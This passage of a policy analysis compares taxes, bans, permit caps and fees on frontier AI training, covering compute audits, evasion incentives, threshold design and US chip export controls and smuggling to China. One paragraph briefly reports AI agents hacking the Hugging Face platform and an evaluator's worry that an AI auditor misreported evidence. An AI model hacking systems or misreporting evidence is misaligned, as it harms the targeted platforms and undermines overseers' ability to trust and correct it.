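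*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes such a system in some detail. An AI company would log every job, along with its owner, its chips, and the code or model it used. AI and human reviewers would then sort the jobs into "capabilities" work, which makes AI more capable, and everything else. About every two weeks, the company would publish the totals for an outside auditor to check. In the paper's example, capabilities research takes 64% of the company's compute, serving customers takes 19%, and research that doesn't improve capabilities takes 4%.

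Dean and Larsen say that the basic version isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown in AI development. They estimate that with additional measures, auditors could limit the error to about 6%, even if companies were trying hard to cheat. Nobody has built such a system, and in a blog version of the proposal, they say they are not very confident in any of its details.

OpenAI had an estimated 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If the error is 6% of all the company's compute, the auditors could overlook the work of about 102,000 H100s. At full rated speed, those would perform nearly 9×10^26 FLOP in 100 days, about 13 times the estimate of GPT-5's training compute that Rahman cites. At 40% of full speed, which is closer to what real training runs achieve, they would perform about five times that estimate. If the 6% applies only to capabilities research, the auditors could overlook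 about 65,000 H100s, which is still enough for a frontier run.

Under a tax of $1 billion per 10^27 FLOP on all capabilities research, OpenAI would owe about $9.4 billion for the 100 days if it divided its compute as in the example. If it hid 6% of its total compute, it would still pay $8.5 billion, or 91% of what it owed, which would satisfy most tax offices.

Under a ban, the same error could be a disaster, because the missing 6% might be the largest training run in the world. The next table shows how accurate an audit of OpenAI would have to be to rule out a forbidden run without other evidence.

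| Limit on a training run | Share of OpenAI's compute needed to reach it in 100 days |
|---|---|
| 10^27 FLOP | 6.8% |
| 10^26 FLOP | 0.68% |
| 10^25 FLOP | 0.068% |
| 10^24 FLOP | 0.0068% |

These shares assume full rated speed. At 40% of that speed, they would be two and a half times as large. An audit with a 6% error could therefore just about enforce a limit of 10^27 FLOP on runs of 100 days. It couldn't enforce the limit of 10^24 FLOP in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, which is presumably one reason the treaty also relies on continuous monitoring and on-site inspectors.

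A tax on final training runs alone would be almost as vulnerable as a ban. In Dean and Larsen's example, all research takes 68% of a company's compute. If final runs take a tenth of that, as at OpenAI, they take about 7% of the total. A tax on final runs could then lose nearly all its revenue to an error of 6% of total compute, while a tax on all capabilities research would lose less than a tenth.

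Understating compute cuts a developer's bill by a larger share under a steep tax than under a flat one. If the tax rises with the square of compute, a developer who understates a run by 6% pays about 12% less. On the $100 billion tax for a run of 10^28 FLOP, that saves nearly $12 billion.

A company might not be able to use the whole 6% for a single run, because part of the error would come from thousands of small jobs that reviewers had honestly miscategorised, and a company can't easily combine those. Auditors could also look at the largest jobs first, as AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* suggests. Dean and Larsen would have each company describe perhaps 30 of its non-capabilities projects, chosen at random in proportion to their compute. If a run disguised as safety research used 6% of a company's compute, and its real safety research used 4%,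 each random choice would have a 60% chance of picking the disguised run. The 30 choices would almost certainly include it, though the auditor would still have to recognise it from the description.

Larsen and Dean would cap capabilities research, for instance at 15% of a company's compute, rather than ban it. With an error of six percentage points, a company that reported 15% might be using 21%, 40% more than the cap allows. The cap would still greatly reduce the research, since the company in their example started at 64%. A limit on a company's total research is therefore easier to enforce with imperfect audits than a ban on any single large run.

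### What it costs to search the records

In the liquor example, the tax fails when searching a shop's books costs more than a conviction is worth. An investigation at OpenAI gives some idea of the cost of searching an AI company's records. In 2026 METR, an independent evaluator, investigated how OpenAI's AI agents had hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) reports that METR had to examine about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long, and 1.2 million pieces of files. Using AI to read them cost roughly $400,000.

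That is very little compared with a $1 billion tax bill. Suppose the government pays a successful auditor 1% of the unpaid tax, or $10 million, and proving the case costs $1 million. If K is $400,000, only about 4% of developers cheat in Glaeser and Shleifer's model. Frontier runs are so few, and each is worth so much, that a government can afford to examine all of them closely, whereas a liquor inspector might spend a day on the books to recover a few hundred dollars.

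Finding a hidden run would cost more than METR's figure of $400,000, which left out its own staff's time. METR also knew that an incident had happened and had OpenAI's help, and it worried that the AI might have misreported the evidence. If K were $4 million instead, the share who cheat would rise to about 44%, but the tax would still be in the third row of the liquor table, where enforcement is worthwhile. The bigger danger, which a ban doesn't remove, is that inspectors can't find the run however much they spend.

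### Employees and competitors

Glaeser and Shleifer thought that simple rules were especially useful when private citizens do much of the enforcement. For frontier AI, a company's own staff, its cloud provider and its rivals are the most likely to notice a violation, because passers-by can't see what is running inside a data center.

Without a public register of declared runs, employees can report a banned run much more easily than one whose size the company has understated to the tax office. An engineer who works on a banned run knows that it is happening and probably knows that it is far above the limit. Under a tax, the same engineer may know the run's size but not what the company declared. A register would let the engineer compare the two. The difference between a ban and a tax is smaller if the developer hides a whole run from the tax office, since everyone involved must know that it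 is secret.

Governments could pay whistleblowers. A reward of 10% of a $1 billion tax would be $100 million, enough to tempt almost anyone on the team. Glaeser and Shleifer's warning about false cases also applies here, though a run on thousands of chips should leave records that investigators can use to check an accusation. Whistleblowers are less help with small sites, which employ fewer people and leave fewer traces, as Koopmanschap and Barten point out.

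Competitors have a motive to report violations under both policies. A company that obeys a ban doesn't want a rival to get ahead by breaking it, and one that pays a $1 billion tax doesn't want a rival to save that money by evading it. But competitors seldom have proof, because a model's abilities give only a rough idea of the compute used to train it. Larsen and Dean hope that audited disclosures would let competitors trust a company that says it is slowing down, so that they slow down too.

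Disclosure might also make managers police their own companies. Dean and Larsen want false reports to carry legal liability, as false financial statements do, because a chief executive who has to sign the figures will want to be sure of them. They admit that this won't stop executives who lie or staff who deceive their managers.

### Making a forbidden run visible

A government could make a ban on training easier to police by banning something inspectors can see. In a large training run, thousands of chips constantly exchange data, while answering text questions requires much less traffic between groups of chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* therefore considers limits on the data flowing in and out of each group especially promising. An inspector could then check the network connections without working out what every job is for, and a fast connection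 where none is allowed would itself be a violation.

A government that taxes training runs can't use this method everywhere, because developers who pay the tax need fast connections. It could allow these connections only at licensed sites and measure the compute used there. It would then be enforcing a ban everywhere else, and the tax office would face its measuring problems at only a few sites.

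*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* lists several technical restrictions of this kind and suggests that any one of them would probably make training with current algorithms infeasible. Its author guesses that developers would need at least a year to find a way around them, unless AI was rapidly speeding up the research. Governments might also need about a year to put the restrictions in place.

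Much of the equipment for verification doesn't exist yet. The think tank IFP recommends that the United States build a first fully verifiable data centre and that intelligence agencies develop their own ways to monitor compute. David (in Somerville), who says he is not an expert, concludes in *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* (2026) that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. A government could start collecting a tax sooner, from cloud bills and companies' own declarations, but for now it would have few ways to check those declarations.

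## Taxing or banning chips, data centres or training runs

Inspectors can't yet see much of what happens inside a data centre, so a government might prefer to tax or ban something easier to observe. It could tax or ban chip sales, the construction or operation of data centres, the rental of computing hours, training runs, or the sale of a model's output in tokens. Chips and sales are easier to count than training, but most of them have little to do with dangerous runs.

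| Point of tax or ban | What officials measure | Who pays or must stop | Link to dangerous training | Main escape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip sale | Number and speed of chips | Chip seller or buyer | Weak, since the same chips serve customers | Smuggling, or using chips bought earlier |
| Data centre | Electricity, receipts or capacity | Operator | Weak, for the same reason | Smaller sites, or sites abroad |
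| Rented computing hours | Chip-hours on the bill | Cloud company or its customer | Fairly weak, unless the bill separates training from other work | Owning chips instead of renting them |
| Training run | FLOP | Developer | Closest | Hiding, splitting or under-reporting the run |
| Tokens | Number of tokens or their price | AI company or user | Very weak | Running a model privately |

### Why a token tax barely touches training

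A token tax applies to the use of finished models. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, propose a surcharge on sales to final consumers but not to other businesses. At a rate of 10%, an AI company would pay the government 10 cents for every dollar of tokens it sold to consumers. Training involves no sale, so a developer could carry out the largest run in the world and owe nothing until it sold tokens from the model. It would never owe anything if it kept the model for its own research or for hacking.

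A bill that Representative Greg Casar introduced in August 2026 shows how weakly a tax on AI companies can be tied to training. Large AI companies would pay a share of the value of their tokens or of their AI revenue, whichever came to more (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers*, 2026). The rates would start at 2% of token value and 3% of revenue, and rise with unemployment (Osmonbekov, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*, 2026). At its pace in the first half of 2026, Anthropic takes in about $33 billion a year, so it would owe roughly $1 billion. That equals the tax on a run of 10^27 FLOP in the earlier examples, but the amount owed under the bill would not depend on how many frontier models Anthropic trained that year, if any.

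The tax would make new models slightly less profitable. If a developer expects $10 billion of revenue from a model and can't raise its prices, a 3% tax costs it $300 million. An expected profit of $3 billion would fall to $2.7 billion, so the developer would still go ahead. The tax would prevent only runs that were barely worth doing.

A token tax might lead to a few more training runs. Faivre and Cen warn that taxing the AI that companies buy could encourage them to develop their own, though they doubt that many would if the tax rate were low, because developing a model is so expensive. Downloading an open model and running it privately is much cheaper, and Irwin and colleagues treat this as an unsolved enforcement problem. Casar's bill would charge companies that run open models, but only if they use them to cut workforce costs.

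Irwin and colleagues prefer a tax on tokens to a tax on FLOP because tokens are a steadier measure of the work that AI replaces. If better software halves the FLOP needed to write the code for a website, the FLOP tax on that job also halves, although the code is worth as much as before. This is a good argument if the government wants to replace lost taxes on wages, but it doesn't help with a training run that endangers people before anyone buys a token.

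Casar had earlier suggested a tax that would cover training. In The American Prospect's *Tax AI to Create Jobs* (2026), he wanted to measure the computing power used to train and run models as well as tokens, so that companies couldn't game the token count. His office's summary of the August bill mentions only tokens and revenue.

Senator Mark Kelly's bill would tax AI use by the amount of data it generates. Leahey (2026) points out that the bill taxes "computational processing" but defines a unit of it as 10 kilobytes of data. Ten kilobytes can hold a few pages of chatbot text or the result of a calculation that took a week. If the tax applied to a finished model, a trillion parameters stored at two bytes each would count as 200 million units, however much compute was used to train the model.

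### Why a chip tax hits harmless work

An H100 costs about $31,000. Running at full rated speed for four years, it would perform about 1.3×10^23 FLOP. If training were taxed at $1 billion per 10^27 FLOP, the equivalent tax on the chip would be about $126,000, making it five times as expensive. A hospital that bought the chip to read scans would pay the same tax as a frontier developer.

If final training runs use 7% of all chip time, as estimated earlier for a company like OpenAI, the government could cut the tax to 7% of $126,000, or about $8,800 a chip, so that total revenue matched the damage from training. But the tax on the chips for a run of 10^27 FLOP would then be only $70 million instead of $1 billion, and the rest of the revenue would come from chips doing other work. A uniform chip tax is therefore either far too high for harmless work or far too low for frontier training.

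A tax on chips has an advantage for enforcement because the buyer pays it before any run begins, so hiding the run doesn't avoid the tax. An evader has to find untaxed chips, which is hard when so few companies make these chips.

However, neither a tax nor a ban on new chip sales affects the chips developers already have. At full rated speed, the 1.7 million H100-equivalents OpenAI had at the end of 2025 could perform 10^27 FLOP in about a week. A sales ban would slow the growth of frontier training, but training would stop only as the existing chips wore out or became obsolete.

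A refundable deposit might avoid penalising some harmless work. In *AI Cap-and-Trade*, Bornstein and Bedi (2026) suggest that developers could pay a deposit before training and get it back with interest if the model caused no safety problems for a set period. They cite bottle deposits as a precedent and report that people in Michigan returned 95% of bottles after the first year.

A government could take a similar deposit on each chip and refund it for the hours that the owner proved the chip had spent on work other than training. To get its money back, a developer would have to show inspectors the records that a dishonest one would want to hide under a tax on training runs. Inspectors would still have to tell training from other work, and at $126,000 per chip, the deposits for OpenAI's computing power alone would come to $214 billion.

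### Data centres and rented hours

Officials can read a data centre's electricity meter without knowing anything about AI. Representative Andrea Salinas has proposed a tax of 1 cent per kilowatt-hour on data centres with more than 1 megawatt of capacity, according to Leddy in *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*. A run of 10^27 FLOP on 100,000 H100s would use about 280 million kilowatt-hours, so the tax would be about $2.8 million. To charge $1 billion for the run, the government would need a rate of about $3.60 per kilowatt-hour, which would also apply to the electricity used by hospital databases and video services in large data centres.

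Cloud bills measure computing more directly. Faivre and Cen note that a tax on rented computing covers both training and the use of finished models, but that a company can avoid it by building its own data centre. OpenAI and Anthropic would pay the tax because they rent nearly all their chips, while Google would not pay it on the chips it owns.

*Proposal for the Taxation of Data Centers* (2026), by Senator Ron Wyden's Democratic staff on the Senate Finance Committee, is meant to close this gap. It would tax what data-centre operators receive from customers at a "low single-digit rate". For the largest companies, the tax office would also add up each data centre's costs, including part of the cost of its buildings and equipment, and add a normal profit. The company would pay tax on that total or on its receipts, whichever was higher. If a data centre cost $1 billion a year and the profit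 margin was 20%, a 3% tax would come to at least $36 million, even if the company used all the computing itself.

The minimum might apply to operators with more than $25 billion of data-centre assets. It might also apply wherever one customer uses more than half of a data centre and spends at least $2 billion a year on data-centre services overall. A big customer could perhaps avoid the minimum by renting 49% of each of several data centres from smaller operators. The proposal exempts small local operators that don't sell to the biggest cloud companies. Public Citizen (2026) wants a safeguard to stop those companies from exploiting the exemption.

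Even if nobody avoided it, this tax would have little effect on frontier runs. If the computing for a run costs $0.5 billion, a 3% tax adds $15 million.

A ban at the same point would be much more drastic. NOTUS's *Democrats’ Split on AI Grows as a New Plan Emerges* presents Wyden's tax as an alternative for Democrats who don't want the moratorium on data centres that progressives have proposed. A moratorium on construction would probably be easy to enforce, but like a ban on chip sales, it wouldn't stop developers from carrying out frontier runs on existing computers.

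### What the proposals are for

Most of the American proposals aim to raise money or help workers, so their sponsors may not mind that the proposals don't cover training. Gordon and Patel, in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, complain that the debate moved to "which tax?" before anyone had settled what lawmakers want a tax to do.

Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *The future of tax policy*, worry that AI will reduce demand for human labour, and so revenue from wage taxes. They argue that governments can tax the final services people buy but should be more careful about taxing investment in productive capital. A frontier run is an investment in future services, so a government that followed this rule and ignored harm to third parties would not tax it. Korinek and Lockwood think it may become desirable in the longer term to tax the resources that AI systems themselves accumulate.

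*34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists ten taxes on data centres, two on chips, three on data, ten on AI companies and products, four on automation and five general reforms. None specifically taxes training runs, though some would make them more expensive. Ramzanali wants taxes to make companies pay their fair share, compensate communities near data centres, discourage layoffs and speculative investment, and check the power of large companies.

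Faivre and Cen consider catastrophic risk and suggest taxing large developers' profits above some ordinary level, partly because companies could restructure to stay below a threshold based on model size. Kelly's bill also includes a tax on excess profits, according to Roll Call's *Tech taxes would drive Kelly’s labor-focused ‘AI Horizon Fund’* (2026). Such a tax might pay for inspectors, but it's poorly suited to discouraging dangerous runs. Ramzanali notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are not profitable, so for now they would owe nothing, however dangerous their models were.

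Senator Bernie Sanders instead proposes a one-time tax, paid in shares, that would give the government half of each of the largest AI companies. A company would owe the tax whether or not it trained another model, so the tax wouldn't make the next run more expensive. But the shares would carry votes, and with half the votes the government might be able to block a run, which would be closer to a ban than to a Pigovian tax.

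### Kinks and notches

A tax or ban on training runs will probably have a threshold, so that universities and small companies can ignore it. How the tax begins at the threshold affects how many developers try to keep their runs below it, or falsely report that they do.

Suppose the threshold is 10^26 FLOP and the rate is $100 million per 10^26 FLOP. If the tax applies only to compute above the threshold, each extra FLOP costs more past that point, but the total bill rises gradually from zero. Economists call this a *kink*. If crossing the threshold makes the whole run taxable, the bill jumps from zero to $100 million, which economists call a *notch*.

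| Size of run | Tax on compute above the threshold (kink) | Tax on the whole run (notch) |
|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | $0 | $0 |
| 1.01×10^26 FLOP | $1 million | $101 million |
| 2×10^26 FLOP | $100 million | $200 million |
| 10^27 FLOP | $900 million | $1 billion |

Suppose a developer wants a run of 2×10^26 FLOP, and the second half of it is worth $150 million. With a kink, the developer pays $100 million in tax for that half and goes ahead. With a notch, it would pay $200 million, so it stops at the threshold. If every further 10^26 FLOP is also worth $150 million, crossing the notch is worthwhile only for a run larger than 3×10^26 FLOP, so no developer would openly choose a size between the threshold and that point.

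A ban is an extreme notch because an honest developer loses everything it would have gained above the threshold. For a dishonest developer, the jump at the threshold is the average cost of evasion, which was $1.4 billion in the earlier example.

A notch also makes small lies profitable. A developer with a run of 1.01×10^26 FLOP can escape the tax by understating its compute by 1%, which saves $1 million with a kink and $101 million with a notch. Under a ban, the same lie makes an illegal run look legal. No inspector can measure compute to within 1%, so a notch or a ban would need a margin for error, which developers would learn to use.

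Developers can also stay below the threshold by splitting a run. Dividing a run of 1.2×10^26 FLOP in two saves $20 million with a kink and $120 million with a notch. Dividing a run of 10^27 FLOP into ten saves similar amounts under both, $900 million with a kink and $1 billion with a notch. Ten separate small models aren't a substitute for one large one, but a developer could pause training, save the model and call the next stage a new run. To prevent this, the tax or ban has to count a model's total compute across stages, as the EU AI Act does.

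Income tax provides some evidence about how people respond to thresholds. The economist Emmanuel Saez found in 2010 that Americans' reported incomes bunched at the first kink in a tax credit for low earners, but only among the self-employed, whose income no employer reports. He found no bunching at most other kinks, and showed that tax evasion could explain the pattern. Pakistan's income tax once had notches, where earning slightly more could leave a taxpayer with less money after tax. Henrik Kleven and Mazhar Waseem found in 2013 that there was large, sharp bunching just below these notches, but that most people with incomes just above one didn't respond, even though they would have been better off earning less.

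Frontier developers will probably respond more than those taxpayers did. They choose the size of a run deliberately and have expert advisers. Like the self-employed, they also keep their own records, unless a cloud company reports for them. But a notch has to be big enough to be worth avoiding. Salinas's electricity tax appears to have one at 1 megawatt, but a data centre just above that size would owe at most about $88,000 a year, and few owners would redesign a building to save that.

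### Moving abroad

A company can escape a national tax on data centres by building them elsewhere, and a ban gives it even more reason to do so. Leddy reports that the Tax Foundation thinks ending tax breaks for American data centres, as Wyden and Senator Mark Warner have proposed, may drive investment overseas. Leddy also reports that Scott Lincicome of the Cato Institute says the same about blocking data centres altogether.

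Suppose moving training abroad costs $2 billion. A developer whose run is worth $3 billion would move to escape a ban, but not a $1 billion tax. If it plans four such runs and has to move only once, moving saves it $4 billion in tax, so it would move under either policy. A tax that is low compared with the value of one run may therefore still lead a company to build its next data centre abroad.

A company can also avoid a national tax or ban on chip sales by installing its chips in another country. A tax on hours of rented computing doesn't cover a foreign cloud company unless the government charges the customer. The Senate Finance Committee's Democratic staff leave the treatment of foreign data centres for later, and suggest that America's lead in infrastructure may keep some companies from leaving. For data centres in space, they propose taking the tax out of American customers' payments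 if the operator claims that its satellites are outside the United States.

Token taxes are the hardest to escape by moving, but they also have the least effect on training. Irwin and colleagues would charge them where the user is, so a company that moved its computers to a low-tax country would still pay on sales to customers at home. Smaller countries might struggle to keep such a tax, since the United States threatened tariffs against countries that taxed its digital companies. Irwin and colleagues suggest that countries could resist such threats better as a group.

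A government could make every company that sells a model in the country pay the tax on its training, wherever the training took place. Under a ban, it could prohibit the sale of any model from a forbidden run. Either rule would make it less profitable to move a commercial run abroad, but wouldn't affect a developer that used its model privately. Officials would also have to rely on foreign records to find out how much compute an overseas run had used.

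### A tax below a line and a ban above it

A government could combine the two policies by taxing runs of up to 10^27 FLOP on the rising schedule described earlier, which reaches $1 billion at that size, and banning larger ones. The tax would have stopped most runs far above that size anyway.

This mixture should lead to less evasion than a ban with a low threshold. Developers of small runs would owe too little tax to bother hiding them, and inspectors could concentrate on the few organisations with enough chips for a banned run.

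Evasion would be easiest just above the line. A developer that wants a run of 2×10^27 FLOP could declare half of it, pay $1 billion in tax and use the legal run to hide the rest. Under a ban that started at 10^24 FLOP, it would have to hide almost the whole run. Officials would already know about the taxed runs, but they would need to watch those near the line continuously and require the developer to stop at the declared amount.

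### Permits under a fixed cap

Christoph proposes another mixture in *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*. The total compute for high-stakes training runs would be capped in each period, and developers would need permits for the compute they used. They could buy these permits from the government or from one another.

Suppose five developers each want to do a training run of 10^27 FLOP, and the runs are worth $4 billion, $3 billion, $2 billion, $1 billion and $0.5 billion. If there are permits for three runs, the first three developers buy them for between $1 billion and $2 billion each. A developer that hides its run saves the price of a permit, just as it would save a tax. If evasion costs $1.4 billion on average and a permit costs $1.2 billion, nobody hides a run.

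If the government cut the cap to one run, the price would have to reach $3 billion before the second developer gave up. But the second and third developers could hide their runs for $1.4 billion each, so three runs would still take place, two of them in secret. A tight cap can therefore cause almost as much evasion as a ban.

Evasion can also rise when the cap stays the same. Suppose new uses for AI double the value of every run. Under a fixed tax of $1.2 billion, the fourth developer, whose run is now worth $2 billion, pays the tax and trains openly. With permits for only three runs, the price of a permit rises until one developer would rather train in secret than pay it. Higher demand therefore increases the reward for evading a cap, whereas under a fixed tax it increases the amount of legal training and leaves the reward for evasion unchanged.

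Christoph would also adjust the number of permits for risk. Independent evaluators would assess each developer's safeguards, and a safer developer would need fewer permits for the same compute. If the multiplier were 0.8 for a safe developer and 1.5 for a careless one, permits for a run of 10^27 FLOP would cost them $0.96 billion and $1.8 billion respectively at the price above. This rewards safety, but the careless developer would pay more for permits than the $1.4 billion it would cost to hide the run. Developers would be most likely to hide the most dangerous runs, unless penalties also rose with risk.

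He argues that regulators could rely on random audits and escalating penalties instead of monitoring every run in real time. The European Union's carbon market survived after governments issued too many permits early on and the price crashed, and he reports that the emissions it covers have since fallen by about 47%. Random audits suit carbon better than frontier training, though, because a single hidden run might do all its harm before the first audit.

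Bornstein and Bedi explain that governments often give carbon permits away to stop companies from moving abroad. One method gives each company permits for a fixed share of its past emissions. If permits for training compute were allocated this way, with a share of 90%, a developer that used 10^27 FLOP in the reference year would get permits for 9×10^26 FLOP. If the government announced this in advance, developers would have a reason to train as much as possible before the scheme began. Bornstein and Bedi want a permit scheme for a different purpose, to make everyday AI use more efficient and reduce its emissions.

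A cap on total compute also doesn't limit the size of any one run. In the example with three permits, one rich developer could buy all three and use them for a single run of 3×10^27 FLOP. This wouldn't matter for carbon, since a tonne does the same harm whoever emits it. But if the danger from AI depends mainly on the largest run, the government would also have to ban runs above a certain size, however many permits the developer held.

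## AI chip exports to China under a ban and under a fee

The United States has tried both a ban and a fee on the chips that frontier training needs. From October 2022 it banned companies from selling the best AI chips to China. In January 2026 it began to allow sales of the Nvidia H200, a powerful but older chip, for a fee of a quarter of the chips' value. Smuggling flourished under the ban. It is hard to tell whether the fee reduced it, mainly because the Chinese government then blocked most of the legal imports.

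### From the 2022 controls to the H200

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, issued its first rule on advanced AI chips on 7 October 2022. A year later, BIS (2023) tightened it. A company could still apply for a licence to sell a restricted chip to China, but officials refused by default, so the controls worked as a ban.

Nvidia then designed a weaker chip, the H20, that stayed within the limits. This was avoidance rather than evasion. According to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s, with the computing power of about 220,000 H100s, before the United States restricted that chip too in April 2025. The US government lifted the restriction in July, but China then limited H20 imports.

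| Period | American policy | Chinese policy |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 to April 2025 | Best chips banned, H20 allowed from 2024 | No known limit on imports |
| April to July 2025 | H20 banned as well | No known limit on imports |
| July 2025 to January 2026 | H20 allowed again | H20 imports restricted |
| From January 2026 | H200 allowed for a 25% fee, newer Blackwell chips still banned | Most H200 imports blocked |

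Avoidance continues on an even larger scale. *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters story published by AsiaOne, reports that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than 3 million of a weaker Nvidia card that American rules allow, worth over $35 billion at list price.

### How an import tariff became an export fee

President Trump said in December 2025 that the United States would receive a quarter of the money from H200 sales to China. The US Constitution restricts taxes on exports, so the government collects the fee as a tariff on imports. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, and a laboratory in the United States has to test them before they can go to China. The importer pays 25% of their value when the chips enter the United States. *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026), from the think tank Center for a New American Security, explains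 this route.

The testing requirement makes the fee hard to avoid, because it brings every legal chip for China through American customs. The tariff doesn't apply to chips for American data centres, repairs, research or start-ups, according to Mayer Brown's *Administration Policies on Advanced AI Chips Codified, with Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026). An importer could falsely claim one of these exemptions and then send the chips abroad, but it would also have to evade the export controls, so avoiding the fee would probably not be its main motive.

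The H200 policy combines a fee with licensing conditions. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended the presumption of refusal, but sellers still need a licence for each transaction. They must certify that military users won't get the chips, that American customers won't have to wait longer, and that total exports of a chip to China stay below half of its American sales. CNAS calls these safeguards "almost entirely unenforceable", partly because a Chinese buyer can easily pass the chips on or rent them out.

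The fee also isn't based on expected damage. The H200 does about as much arithmetic per second as the H100. At the H100's price, a 25% fee would be less than $8,000, while the tax in the earlier example of a chip used only for training was $126,000.

### Chips that China wouldn't let in

China never published a ban on H200s. Customs officials reportedly told agents that the chips could not enter, while other officials told companies not to buy them unless necessary. CNAS suggests the ambiguity helped Chinese chip makers such as Huawei keep growing and gave the government leverage before a summit with Trump.

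By May 2026 the United States had approved ten Chinese buyers for Nvidia's H200 chips. Li (2026), in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*, reported in July that deliveries were still negligible. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported that the first chips arrived in August under Chinese import licences. Each company could reportedly buy up to 100,000 chips but had to keep most of them outside mainland China.

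Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed H200-family products to China in the quarter ending 25 October. If their customs value was close to the sale price, the fee brought in about $600 million. Nvidia then stopped shipping them. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that the company's interim chief executive gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent.

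By early November, several large Chinese internet companies had about 10,000 H200s each. Two people told Reuters that about 600,000 more were in Hong Kong, pending permission to enter the mainland. The 600,000 figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's sales. Even at $20,000 a chip, $2.4 billion would buy only 120,000 H200s, and deliveries before that quarter were small. If 600,000 is right, the chips in Hong Kong have nearly as much computing power as all the chips Epoch AI thinks smugglers had brought into China by the end of 2025.

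Reuters' sources also said small quantities of H200s had reached the mainland through intermediaries and indirect routes. Some people were apparently evading China's limits on a chip that the United States was willing to sell. An American fee can't prevent this, since paying it doesn't give anyone permission to import the chips into China.

### Counting smuggled chips from both ends

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That is about a third of China's AI compute and 3% of the world's, which would give China about 9% of the world's total. This is consistent with a separate estimate in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* that about 10% of the AI compute produced since 2022 ended up in China.

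A smuggled chip normally has to leave a legal supply chain and then reach a buyer in China. Epoch AI therefore estimated the smuggled total in two ways, once from evidence of diversion and once from evidence of resale.

To estimate diversion, Epoch AI collected allegations from indictments and news reports covering 2024 and 2025. These involve about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents, and two cases account for almost 90% of that computing power. Epoch AI then reduced the total, because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China, and increased it to include undiscovered smuggling, which gave an estimate of 530,000 H100-equivalents.

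Epoch AI estimated resales of smuggled chips in China by multiplying the number of sellers by the number of chips each might sell. Reporters had found more than 70 distributors in one investigation and nearly 100 shops in another. Epoch AI estimated that there were between 38 and 150 sellers in 2024 and that a typical seller sold between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. Taking the middle of each range, 75 sellers with 1,600 chips each would have sold 120,000 chips. The full estimate is higher because it includes a few very large sellers and allows for buyers who arrange their own smuggling.

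| Method | Middle estimate, H100-equivalents | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Diversion | 530,000 | 180,000 to 1.6 million |
| Resale | 700,000 | 230,000 to 2.3 million |
| Combined | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

To combine the two methods, Epoch AI simulated each many times and averaged the results, giving more weight to the diversion method. The combined interval has a higher lower bound than either method's own interval, partly because averaging narrows the spread. This narrowing would be reasonable if the methods had independent errors, but some of the same cases appear in both.

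Earlier estimates are similar. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, while Epoch AI's figure for that year is 169,000. ChinaTalk, a publication about Chinese technology, estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents for 2024 and 2025 together. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS estimate and Epoch AI based much of its resale model on CNAS's model.

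### The assumed detection rate

Nobody knows what share of smuggling has been uncovered. Epoch AI's central assumption is about 25%. Its main text gives a 90% range of 10% to 80%, but a note gives 10% to 60%.

A middle estimate of 530,000 diverted H100-equivalents and a detection rate of about 25% imply that about 130,000 of the alleged H100-equivalents really reached China. If we hold the 130,000 fixed, changing the detection rate greatly changes the diversion estimate. The last column assumes that China had 1.2 million H100-equivalents from legal imports and its own factories, as Epoch AI's figures imply.

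| Share of smuggling detected | Total smuggled, H100-equivalents | Share of China's AI compute |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.3 million | 52% |
| 25% | 520,000 | 30% |
| 50% | 260,000 | 18% |
| 80% | 160,000 | 12% |

Smuggling could therefore be China's main source of AI chips or a fairly small one, depending on a number that Epoch AI had to guess. Epoch AI says the true total is almost certainly above 300,000, but its own diversion model gives a 5% chance that the total is below 180,000.

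Epoch AI chose 25% partly because studies suggest that about 25% of tax evasion and about 33% of corporate fraud is detected. This is sensible when there is no better evidence, but the estimate can't help decide whether a ban is easier to police than a tax, because it is partly based on how often tax evasion is detected.

The rate is the share of smuggled computing power that has turned up in an indictment or a news report. It also differs from the chance of punishment, which was 25% in the earlier examples, because a smuggler can be named in the news without ever being tried.

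### Malaysian trade records and American prosecutions

Trade statistics provide a check that doesn't need an assumed detection rate. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Smuggling could explain the gap, because smugglers have more reason to lie to Malaysian customs about exports than to Chinese customs about imports.

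The gap is $3.2 billion, enough to buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents at the average price in the largest American case. That is 27% of Epoch AI's middle estimate. Honest trade can also produce gaps, because countries may value the same goods differently or disagree about where a shipment came from. But these differences probably don't explain why five-sixths of the servers are missing from Malaysia's records.

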